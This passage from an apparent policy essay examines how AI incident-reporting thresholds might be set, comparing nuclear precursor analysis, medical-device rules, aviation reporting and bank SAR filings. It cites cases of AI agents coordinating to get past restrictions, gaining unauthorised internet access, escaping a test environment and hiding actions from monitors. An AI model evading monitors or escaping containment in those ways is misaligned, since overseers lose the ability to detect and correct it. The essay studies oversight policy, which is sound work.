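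Outside estimates help with bias, but outsiders usually have less access to the model, and some of them want regulation as much as the company wants to avoid it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and another estimate their likelihood and cost, much as an insurance underwriter would. Keeping the groups independent makes it harder for anyone to leave out a scenario because the resulting estimate might be inconvenient.

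*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries a cheaper method alongside human judgement. A language model plays a series of experts and gives an estimate in each role, and the method averages the estimates. This could produce numbers quickly after an incident. But 50 experts played by one model may share blind spots, and averaging does not remove an error they all make. A developer should certainly not use the model under investigation to play the experts.

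Another solution is to stop asking the developer for a probability. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, countries must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Its proposed system would immediately escalate an incident if a model helped with a mass-casualty weapon, someone stole its weights, or its developer lost control of it, even if no one had yet been harmed.

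They justify such a list where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm. The second condition reintroduces a judgement about probability, but a public body would make it once, in advance, for a whole class of events. This is much better than having each developer privately judge its own incident.

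A list can still miss incidents. When Gomez and colleagues tried their system on ten incidents, it escalated five, gave two a lower level of alert, and discarded three. Gomez and colleagues had classed one of the discarded incidents, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, as a near miss.

### Facts that look harmless one at a time

The warning signs before the Hugging Face breach looked much less serious separately than together. An employee who assessed only the agents' messages to one another in May, or only the outage in July, could reasonably have thought there was almost no chance of a catastrophe. Combined with the unauthorised internet access, the messages and the outage suggested that the agents were coordinating and getting past their limits.

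The original test applies to the company's activity as a whole, so it does not require anyone to assess facts separately. This becomes a problem when a statute turns the test into a duty to report an *incident*. The developer then has to decide whether to report each time something happens, and each decision can be defensible on its own.

Gomez and colleagues contrast SB 53's single-incident condition with an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms, which requires them to combine related computer incidents with the same root cause. Their own trial included the image generator Grok, which had produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. They thought one image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, while the whole episode would rate four or five.

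That episode involved past harm, but the same approach could work for warning signs, since several weak signals can add up to strong evidence. But a rule that groups incidents by root cause depends on knowing the cause. In May, OpenAI might have blamed the messages on a configuration error and the internet access on a software flaw, and counted them separately. Grouping events by what the agent did, such as getting past a restriction, would require less investigation.

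Gomez and colleagues suggest a different trigger for continuing problems, an abnormal change in their frequency or severity. When events are rare, it could take a long time to detect a real change this way. If the developer in Case C found three hidden actions in one batch of 200,000 sessions and six in the next, the rate would appear to have doubled. But if the true rate had not changed, at least six of the nine actions would still fall in the second batch about a quarter of the time by chance.

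Some patterns also appear only across companies. If five developers each see one agent hide an action, each may treat it as an oddity. Only someone who receives reports from all five can see that it happens across the industry, but the developers would not send those reports if the rule required each to judge its own event in isolation.

### Correction that comes too late

A vague threshold can work in securities law because lawsuits gradually clarify it. When a company stays silent and its investors lose money, a court decides whether the information it withheld was material, and other companies adjust to the ruling. After Vale's dam in Brazil collapsed, the company's securities fell by 25% and the SEC sued. The lawsuit did nothing for the people who had died, but it warned other mining companies.

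This process works only if disasters are small enough for the legal system to survive and common enough to produce a series of cases. The most extreme catastrophes would leave nobody to sue. One that killed a million people might bankrupt the developer, which could then pay only a small part of the damages. The threat of those damages would not have deterred the developer much beforehand, as in the earlier example, where its investors' expected loss was only $5 million.

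Before a catastrophe there may be no losses, and so no cases. A developer could set its private threshold far too high for years without anyone outside the company finding out, and each year without losses would seem to confirm that the threshold was right.

Regulators can supply some of the missing correction by penalising developers that fail to report, even when no harm follows. SB 53 allows this in principle, but its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a fifth of the expected loss to investors alone. More usefully, a regulator could check a developer's estimates against smaller, more frequent events, as Ord and colleagues recommend for risk estimates in general. If a developer predicted one escape per million test runs and saw three in the first 100,000, the chance of seeing at least that many under its own prediction would be about 1 in 6,500, and the regulator could reasonably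 stop trusting its other estimates.

A good record on small escapes would not prove that the developer was right about large disasters. The two patterns in the table start with the same probability of 100 deaths, but their probabilities of a million deaths differ by a factor of 10,000.

### What better wording can fix

Lawmakers could redraft the test to measure harm to the public and to count related events together. The new test could also require a report whenever there is a plausible route to mass death that the developer cannot rule out. Case B would then be reportable, and the developer in Case C would have to report the three sessions along with any others in which a model had evaded its monitors. Case A would probably qualify too, unless the developer could show why the agent had been unable to do any damage. Developers would have less to gain from a low estimate, because most cases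 would not require an estimate.

However the test is worded, lawmakers will have to choose a cut-off without knowing how likely extreme harms are or what the chance of disaster would be if a safety argument failed. Their choice will depend partly on how many false alarms they are willing to accept. Better wording cannot replace the investors who eventually discover what a company knew. If nobody outside the developer can inspect its records, even a well-drafted duty to report depends on the developer's good faith.

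## Near misses as evidence: thresholds in nuclear power, medicine and aviation

Developers cannot reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they can often tell when a safeguard against it has failed. A reporting rule can therefore require them to report an event because of what it shows about the safeguards, even if the event was unlikely to hurt anyone. Nuclear plants, makers of medical devices and airlines have worked under rules of this kind for decades.

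Suppose a developer relies on a sealed test environment, a monitor and a person who can shut an agent down. If each fails independently once in 1,000 uses, all three fail together once in a billion. Once an agent has escaped from the environment, only two safeguards remain, and the chance that both fail is one in a million. A conditional threshold is based on this second figure, which is how likely serious harm would be given that the event has happened, or if it happened again.

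An escape is also evidence about how often the sealed environment fails. One company may see too few failures to learn much from them, which is a reason to collect reports from several companies.

### What two failures can show

Suppose a developer believes that a safeguard fails once in 1,000 uses. The developer can write this belief as a beta distribution, Beta(1, 999), which carries the same weight as having seen one failure and 999 successes. The estimated failure rate is the first number divided by the sum of the two. To update the belief, the developer adds new failures to the first number and new successes to the second.

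The safeguard then fails twice in 100 uses. Four other developers get the same result with similar safeguards, so the five together have seen 10 failures in 500 uses.

| | Failures | Successes | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 1 | 999 | 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001 |
| One developer adds 2 failures and 98 successes | 3 | 1,097 | 3 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 0.0027 |
| Five developers add 10 failures and 490 successes | 11 | 1,489 | 11 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 0.0073 |

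The safeguards failed 2% of the time in both calculations, but the pooled estimate is almost three times as high because the starting belief has the weight of 1,000 uses, and 100 new uses shift it much less than 500 do. For the single developer, the 95% range runs from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 150. That includes the original 1 in 1,000, so the developer could reasonably attribute the two failures to bad luck. The pooled range runs from about 1 in 270 to 1 in 80, which excludes the original figure and makes bad luck a poor explanation.

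A developer that is less confident in its starting estimate will revise it faster after failures. If its starting belief had the weight of only 100 uses, the same two failures would raise the estimate to about 1 in 95. A regulator should therefore ask what evidence supports a developer's confidence in a safeguard, because an overconfident company could explain away failures for a long time.

Pooling assumes that the five safeguards share one underlying failure rate. If all 10 failures had happened at one company, the pooled estimate would still be 0.0073, but it would be wrong for every company. Separate estimates would be 0.01 for that company and about 0.0009 for each of the others. The calculation also treats each failure as independent. If one software bug caused both of a developer's failures, those failures reveal only one fault.

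The developers must count uses as well as failures, and it is easy to count the wrong thing. For a monitor, a use is an attempt by a model to hide something. If the monitor in Case C missed three hidden actions but caught 297 others, it failed 1% of the time, whereas if the model made only those three attempts, the monitor failed every time. The total of 200,000 sessions does not show which failure rate is correct.

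### Nuclear plants report from a list

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* lists the events that US nuclear operators must report to the NRC, generally within 60 days of discovery. These include serious damage to a plant's safety barriers and unplanned activations of its emergency cooling. Operators do not have to estimate the chance of a meltdown before they file a report.

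One entry covers anything that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of systems that shut down the reactor, remove leftover heat, control radioactive releases or limit the effects of an accident. "Could have" is usually too vague for a reporting rule, but it is specific enough here because it refers to losing a named function rather than to harming people. An engineer can work out whether a broken valve could have stopped the cooling without estimating how many people a meltdown might kill.

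Operators need not report a single failed component under this entry if a backup in the same system was ready to do the job. But they must report a single cause that disables two independent sets of equipment in one safety system. This priority is sensible for both pumps and AI safeguards, because a shared cause defeats the point of having a backup.

The exception for testing covers an emergency system that starts up as a planned part of a test. One that starts up unexpectedly during a test is generally still reportable. By analogy, Case A would be reportable, because nobody planned for the agent to reach an outside company.

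The report must explain the cause of each failure, if known, and how the operator discovered it. It must also list similar earlier events at the plant and any other equipment that could have done the failed equipment's job. A report on Case A in this format would show whether another safeguard would have stopped the agent from doing damage or whether the developer was lucky.

A list of reportable events can also be too long. NRC staff once recommended dropping a requirement to report whenever a plant was outside its design basis, the conditions its designers had planned for. The requirement sometimes produced reports of "little safety significance", and it is not on the current list.

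### The regulator calculates the odds

Probabilities are calculated after the reports arrive, mostly by the NRC itself. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how its analysts score events. If something has upset the plant, such as a loss of outside power, they estimate the chance of damage to the reactor core given that event. If equipment was out of action but nothing else went wrong, they estimate how much this raised the chance of core damage while the fault lasted.

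An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress and has set itself a target of none a year.

A second analyst checks each evaluation, and the plant's operator gets 30 days to comment on any event that scores as a precursor. The operator can dispute the score, but it cannot avoid filing the original report by producing its own low estimate. For AI developers, the same division of labour would remove much of the temptation to underestimate an incident's probability to keep it below a reporting threshold.

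The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports. The NRC screened out 141 and found nine precursors among the other 24. An inspection found a tenth precursor, which no event report had covered. The operator may have followed the rules, because the failure of one backup among several often doesn't require a report. A regulator that relied only on operators' reports would have missed one of that year's ten precursors.

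Some dramatic events score too low to count. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana burned for 41 minutes, and the reactor shut down automatically. The NRC put the chance of core damage at about six in a million, below the threshold of about 18 in a million for that type of event at Waterford. The agency sets that threshold higher to screen out straightforward shutdowns. A leak from a failed gasket at the FitzPatrick plant in New York did count, because it had impaired an emergency generator for 195 days.

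The programme also considers faults that overlap. In one of the NRC's examples, an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it had not worked since the last successful test. During that month, workers had taken a second generator out of service for five days. Neither outage is very alarming alone, but together they meant that neither generator could have supplied power for those five days. The warning signs at OpenAI in May and July needed to be considered together in the same way. However, NRC analysts usually look back no more than a year for overlapping faults, and they do not redo a completed analysis when a later report reveals another overlap.

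### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Pressure in the cooling system fell, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure. The operators apparently relied on the rising level and wrongly interfered with the pumps that were adding emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone blocked the open valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. The President's Commission that investigated the later accident at Three Mile Island reported that the NRC and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had looked into the event.

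In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in another reactor from the same manufacturer, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its operators also trusted the rising water level and cut back the emergency water. This reactor had been running at nearly full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half of the core melted.

Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed more precise instructions. The President's Commission found that the warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, but the company had not told its customers. Pooling reports helps most in cases like this, where a plant that has seen one stuck valve, or none, has no easy way to learn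 that the problem is common.

A lower reporting threshold would not have prevented the accident, because the regulator and the manufacturer already knew about Davis-Besse. They failed to pass the lesson on to operators of similar reactors. A duty to report misalignment observations could fail in the same way if a state office received the reports and published only annual totals.

The NRC later scored the 1977 event at one in a thousand, the minimum for a significant precursor. It lists 15 significant precursors from 1977 and 1978, and 11 of them have higher scores. An official who ranked them by score and studied only the top 10 would have missed the one that most resembled the coming accident. A single number also cannot convey the valuable detail, which was that trained operators had misunderstood what their instruments showed.

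In 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, an expert committee recommended that the NRC analyse precursors systematically. The agency set up its programme in the summer of 1979. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme's main purpose was to measure the combined risk from all operating plants, not the risk from each one. The NRC also uses event reports to pass lessons on to the industry, which might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island more than a precise risk score would have.

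### If the malfunction happened again

The US rule for medical devices uses a conditional threshold that does not require a model of the whole system. *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a manufacturer 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury "if the malfunction were to recur".

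Suppose a pump starts giving a patient ten times the right dose of a drug, and a nurse notices and unplugs it before the patient is harmed. The manufacturer must still report the malfunction if another overdose would probably cause serious harm. The decision to report therefore depends little on luck, such as whether a nurse was nearby.

Under the device rule, whether a malfunction is reportable also does not depend on how likely it is to recur. A fault that occurs once in a million uses is reportable if it would probably kill the patient when it occurs. Under the probability-magnitude test, a company could multiply the harm by one in a million and conclude that the fault hardly mattered. This difference makes the device rule attractive for rare failures with severe consequences.

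The word "likely" still leaves room for argument. *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, from UTMB, a university medical centre in Texas, treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance of death or serious injury after a recurrence is "not remote". A fault that would kill one patient in ten would meet that standard, but it would not meet a standard that required harm to be more likely than not. A rule for catastrophic risk should use the lower standard or specify a probability, because even a 1% chance of mass death is worth knowing about.

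Device manufacturers cannot easily avoid reporting by staying ignorant. They must investigate each event, and the FDA considers them to know anything they could find out by testing the device. If they do not have all the facts after 30 days, they must file what they have, explain what is missing and add it later. SB 53's deception clause contains no equivalent rules.

The FDA receives over two million reports a year of suspected deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, while the NRC's programme reviewed 165 reports in one year. Far more medical devices than reactors are in use, so the difference does not prove that the device rule is too broad. But no agency could analyse two million reports as carefully as the NRC analyses a couple of dozen. AI agents run in millions of sessions, so in scale of use they are more like medical devices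 than nuclear plants.

### Aviation separates learning from punishment

US aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, of accidents and certain other incidents. These include fires in flight, flight control failures, and crew members becoming too ill or injured to do their jobs. As with the nuclear list, the operator does not have to judge how close the aircraft came to crashing.

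Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can also report mistakes and hazards in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, and removes the names of the people involved before sharing reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days and meets certain other conditions. This gives people a reason to report their own mistakes, though the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. The system receives about 100,000 reports in a typical year.

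As with the AI companies' voluntary disclosures, the number of reports does not measure how often something goes wrong, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. The reports are more useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to put on the mandatory list.

Splitting the two channels avoids a common conflict between learning from incidents and holding people accountable for them. Fear of a fine can keep people from reporting, and a system that promises not to punish anyone is a poor way to enforce the law. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine industries and found that few systems try to serve both purposes. They suggest that AI may need a separate system for each.

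Aviation also collects reports from many types of worker. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes, for groups including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and airport staff. They cite a study estimating that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the wildlife collision database and added details to another 7%. Unlike reports to the confidential system, records this complete can support an estimate of how often something happens.

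Several groups may likewise know different parts of an AI incident. Outsiders detected both the Hugging Face breach and the wiki posts on their own, and a system that accepted reports only from developers would have excluded what they knew.

### How many near misses come before an accident?

Safety managers often repeat a ratio from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance man who wrote in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. The ratio suggests that a company can prevent disasters by reducing small mishaps, and even predict disasters by counting those mishaps.

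The ratio does not support either claim very well. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant and well-known critic of Heinrich, pointed out that the original records are not available to check. He also objected that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. Heinrich's figure described accidents of the same kind happening to the same person, so even if it was right, it could not justify comparing paper cuts with explosions. Before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP had relied heavily on injury rates, which were a poor measure of the risk of a major fire or explosion.

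The NRC's list of significant precursors provides better evidence, although only for one industry. It contains 28 events from the start of 1973 until the accident at Three Mile Island, and 21 from then until 2002, a period in which no US commercial reactor had a similar accident. It contains none after 2002, although it runs to mid-2024. The ratio of significant precursors to such accidents was therefore 28 to 1 in the first period and 21 to 0 in the second, which is far too unstable to use for prediction.

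Adding up the scores is more informative than counting the events. The scores of the 28 earlier precursors add up to about 0.9 expected cases of core damage, and there was one. Those of the 21 later precursors add up to about 0.11, and there were none. The average score fell from roughly 3% to 0.5%, so the later precursors were much less dangerous even though there were nearly as many. The match between expected and actual cases is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because there could easily have been no accidents or two instead of one, and analysts scored the earlier events after they knew about Three Mile Island.

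A few events also account for most of the total. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama scored 40%, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California scored 30%. Together they make up more than three quarters of the expected damage in the earlier period. The pattern has continued at lower levels of risk. The NRC identified 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

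An AI regulator that tracked only the number of near misses could therefore see improvement while the risk was growing. For example, the count would fall if a developer halved its minor escapes but had one in which nearly every safeguard failed.

### AI has no equivalent of the plant model

The NRC can score an event because it has a risk model of every plant. Each model sets out how failures can combine to damage the core and how likely each failure is. Analysts change the plant's model to match what happened, for example by marking a generator as broken, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also fail. The NRC also uses precursors as a "partial check" on the accidents that such models predict.

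Most of these models do not cover fires or floods inside the plant. The NRC finished adding earthquakes only in 2017, and in 2020 it began to consider high winds when assessing broken equipment. Where a model leaves out a hazard, analysts have to judge whether the hazard would push the score past the threshold.

For AI, nobody has a validated model of how an escape, a deception or a weapons capability would lead to mass death. Developers lack reliable failure rates for their safeguards, and they replace their AI models so often that any rates measured last year may no longer apply. Wei and Heim write that the practice of investigating and analysing AI incidents is still immature. A figure of one in a million for an AI incident would look like an NRC score, but little evidence would support it.

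The NRC's precursor programme also leaves out security incidents, in which people try to defeat the safeguards. Unlike a faulty pump, an attacker might wait until a backup is out for maintenance, and so might an AI agent trying to get past its restrictions. An agent can also try again if it fails. This makes the chance that the remaining safeguards will hold much harder to calculate than for faulty equipment, and multiplying their separate failure rates could greatly understate the danger.

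The reporting rules themselves depend much less on a risk model. An operator can check an event against a list, and a manufacturer can ask what would happen if a malfunction recurred, without calculating the chance of a disaster. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a similar approach for AI, in which developers would have to report any event that weakens a claim in their safety argument for an AI model.

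The device question still needs limits when applied to AI. Engineers can usually predict what a pump's malfunction would do to the next patient, but if the escape in Case A happened again, the agent might reach another company and do nothing, or it might reach a hospital. A rule would have to specify whether "recur" means the same escape to the same system or any escape through the same weakness. The second reading makes more sense, because the weakness is what the developer has learned about.

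Case B fits least well because nothing malfunctioned when untrained people did better with the model's help, so there is no failure to imagine recurring. The result would count as a failed safeguard only if the developer had been relying on the model's inability to help with weapons.

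## The costs of reporting too much and too little

A broad duty to report catches more warnings than a narrow one, but every report takes time to write and to read. Lawmakers can choose a threshold by comparing that time with the harm a report might prevent.

### A formula for the threshold

Let *p* be the probability of the harm given the evidence and *L* the loss if it happens, so that the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A report would avert only a share of this loss, *r*. If *C* is the cost of one report, including the time officials spend on it, a report is worthwhile when:

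**p × r × L > C**

The lowest probability worth reporting is therefore *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*). This resembles Learned Hand's formula from the barge case, with *r* added because a report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it.

Suppose the loss is $13 trillion, equivalent to about 915,000 deaths at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death. If a report costs $100,000 and would avert 1% of the loss, the probability threshold for reporting is $100,000 ÷ $130 billion, or about 1 in 1.3 million. Nearly everything that worries a safety team would meet that threshold, unless the law treated such small probabilities as zero.

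The result depends heavily on *r*, which is mostly guesswork. If a report would avert only 0.001% of the loss, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,300. If the regulator cannot act on a report or pass it to anyone who can, *r* is zero and no report is worth filing.

### The reader's time

The formula treats each report separately, but regulators have limited time to read them. Suppose a regulator can study 1,000 full reports a year and developers send 50,000. If officials choose reports at random, each has a 2% chance of being read. The share of the loss it would avert falls from 1% to 0.02%, and the threshold rises to 1 in 26,000. Developers would also have spent $5 billion on the reports, most of which would go unread.

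The regulator would do better to rank the reports and read the most serious 1,000. If the thousandth report would avert $2 million of expected loss, officials should leave unread a report that would avert $500,000, even though that far exceeds its $100,000 cost, because reading it would displace a more valuable one. The cut-off then depends on how many reports the office can handle, and hardly at all on *C*.

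Ranking also needs less information than the formula, because the order stays the same even if every estimate of *p* is 100 times too low. The order would be wrong if one developer were more optimistic than the others, so the regulator should rank reports by the facts in them rather than by the developers' estimates. It should also read a random sample of lower-ranked reports, since a ranking can miss events like the one at Davis-Besse.

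Officials cannot rank reports they have not received, but a short notice contains enough information for a first ranking. If each notice costs $500 to write and takes five minutes to read, 50,000 notices would cost developers $25 million and require about two and a half full-time officials to read them. The regulator could then request full reports on the 1,000 most worrying events, which would cost developers another $100 million. The total of $125 million is a fortieth of the cost of 50,000 full reports.

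The Frontier Model Forum recommends that governments build the capacity to respond while imposing reporting duties. This is good advice, but a government that waited until its office was fully staffed before requiring reports would learn little in the meantime about how many staff it needs.

In Case C, a model hid three actions from its monitors in 200,000 internal sessions. No developer could show that this pattern had less than a 1 in 1.3 million chance of leading to catastrophe, so the formula favours a report. But at a million sessions a day, the same rate would produce about 5,500 hidden actions a year. Full reports on all of them would cost about $550 million and require more than five times the regulator's annual capacity.

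One short notice a quarter would be far more useful. It could give the number of sessions and hidden actions, what the model hid, and how staff found out. The regulator might file the first notice without further action, then ask for a full report if the rate rose or another developer reported the same trick. It should ask for the full report immediately if the model had tampered with the monitors.

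### Banks that cry wolf

A broad reporting duty with heavy penalties for not reporting can produce a very large number of reports, as it has in US banking. A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a customer's transactions look like money laundering or another crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million SARs that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

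The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how more reports can carry less information. In his model, a bank checks a transfer and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The government cannot see the signal, only whether the bank filed a report. The government fines the bank if it failed to report a transfer that is later proved to be laundering, but never for reporting a lawful one.

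Suppose 100 of every 10,000 transfers involve money laundering and a bank's check is right 90% of the time. The check flags 90 of the laundering transfers and 990 innocent ones. If the bank reports only the flagged transfers, one report in 12 involves laundering. If it reports all 10,000, one in 100 does, and the reports don't help investigators choose which transfers to examine.

A bank might still report everything to protect itself. An unflagged transfer has about a 1 in 900 chance of being money laundering. If a report costs $50 and investigators would uncover 10% of unreported laundering, any fine above about $446,000 makes it cheaper to report every transfer. Actual fines have been much larger. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million in 2004, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025.

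Takáts's 2006 draft of the article compares the model with US data. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, as fines rose. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious, and one report named Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

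These figures fit the theory but do not prove it, because prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in investigators' priorities after September 2001. There is also contrary evidence from Italy, where *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This suggests that pressure to report can produce useful information, at least up to a point.

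### What happens to the reports

Few SARs start an investigation. Nicholas Anthony (2026) estimates in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that filings under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind SARs, prompted only about 275 criminal investigations by the US tax agency in 2025. Anthony, who wants to abolish the law, compares this with all 28.7 million filings. But most of those are automatic reports of cash transactions over $10,000, and FinCEN's percentages imply that the 275 investigations are only the ones that began with a SAR. Comparing them with SARs alone is fairer, and gives about one investigation by the tax agency for every 17,500 SARs.

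SARs seem more useful to investigators who already have a suspect. FinCEN reports that 88.6% of the tax agency's new criminal cases had at least one filing linked to the main subject, and that government users searched the data more than 63.9 million times in the year. But a linked filing may not have helped the investigation, and anyone who handles a lot of cash will have filings linked to them. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports. FinCEN therefore cannot tell banks which reports were worth filing.

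The Treasury is trying to get fewer, better reports. Its officials have complained that the system too often measures success by the volume of reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. FinCEN (2026) has proposed letting banks concentrate on higher-risk activity. GAO concluded that changing the threshold for cash reports could reduce the number that go unused without making the rest less helpful.

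An AI regulator could avoid some of these problems. FinCEN receives reports from about 335,000 businesses, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so officials could call a developer that was padding its filings. They could also record from the start which notices led to action. An AI notice can contain more information than the yes-or-no report in Takáts's model, particularly if developers have to say which incidents worry them most.

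A searchable archive of minor AI incidents would still be useful, because an official who hears about a strange behaviour could check whether anyone has seen it before. But it would not replace a system that alerts officials to danger, because a record of early warnings is much less useful after a catastrophe than a money launderer's old transactions are to investigators after an arrest.

### Reports that become evidence

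AI developers currently face much less pressure to report than banks do and have stronger reasons to stay silent. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. These details help other developers prevent the next incident, but they could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, shows why a company might worry that its disclosures will be used against it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state uses this number to argue that the Hugging Face breach was part of a pattern. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Agent Cybersecurity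 Incidents* (2026), OpenAI responded by pointing to its strengthened safeguards and published reports.

The complaint also gives companies a reason to be candid. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations, but a lawyer advising another developer could still draw either lesson from the case.

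Four nonprofits had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) supports its case by quoting the companies' own warnings, including one in Anthropic's filing for its public offering that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The complaint also cites the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily.

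A company can avoid creating such evidence by not looking for incidents. Two developers might have agents that misbehave equally often, but if only one searches its transcripts, only that one will have anything to report. SB 53 makes this worse because its reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. In Takáts's model, by contrast, the bank pays the fine for unreported laundering whether or not it checked the transfer. An AI law could get a similar effect by requiring developers to monitor their agents and penalising them for missing incidents that reasonable monitoring would have found.

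### The OpenAI dismissals

Even a company that looks for problems depends on its staff to report them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information and broke clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a public statement, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

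The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told, only verbally, that the firing was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

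In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns to the press about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak and might serve as an excuse to restrict METR's access.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. But the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking even if they were justified. An engineer who knows that a colleague lost a job after talking to an auditor, but not what the colleague did wrong, will probably say less to the next auditor. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing rules on what staff may share with outside investigators, without revealing anything about the three cases.

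SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general or a federal authority, so it would probably not have covered the conversations with METR, a private nonprofit. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who is eligible. Other employment laws may offer some protection, but a worried employee should not need a lawyer to find out whether they apply.

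Companies reasonably object that broad protection could shield people who leak trade secrets or weapons results. The law could meet much of this objection by naming who may receive protected reports. Staff could then speak freely to the regulator and to company-appointed auditors, while the company could still discipline someone who gave the same material to a newspaper. Even though it offers financial rewards, FinCEN's whistleblower programme evaluated 198 new tips in fiscal year 2025, few enough for an office to read properly.

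### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a company will not face certain consequences if it meets set conditions. It could prevent an incident report from being used in court, or go further and waive penalties for the incident itself.

Suppose a law requires a developer to report a near miss. If the developer stays silent, outsiders have a 2% chance of discovering the event, which would lead to a $100 million lawsuit and SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Reporting avoids the penalty but raises the chance of the lawsuit to 5%, unless a safe harbour stops plaintiffs from using the report.

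| Developer's choice | Chance of lawsuit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 2% | $2,020,000 |
| File a full report, with no safe harbour | 5% | $5,100,000 |
| File a full report, with a safe harbour | 2% | $2,100,000 |
| File a $500 notice, with a safe harbour | 2% | $2,000,500 |

Without a safe harbour, a developer that cared only about money would stay silent. With one, the short notice is already the cheapest choice, but the full report still costs slightly more than silence unless the maximum penalty is raised above $5 million.

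The objection to safe harbours is that they weaken accountability. If an agent damages a hospital's systems, the developer's own report may be the best evidence the hospital has. Keeping only the report out of court is a tolerable compromise, because the hospital's lawyers could still demand the underlying logs and question the engineers. Waiving liability for the incident would be much harder to defend, because the hospital would have to pay for damage it did not cause.

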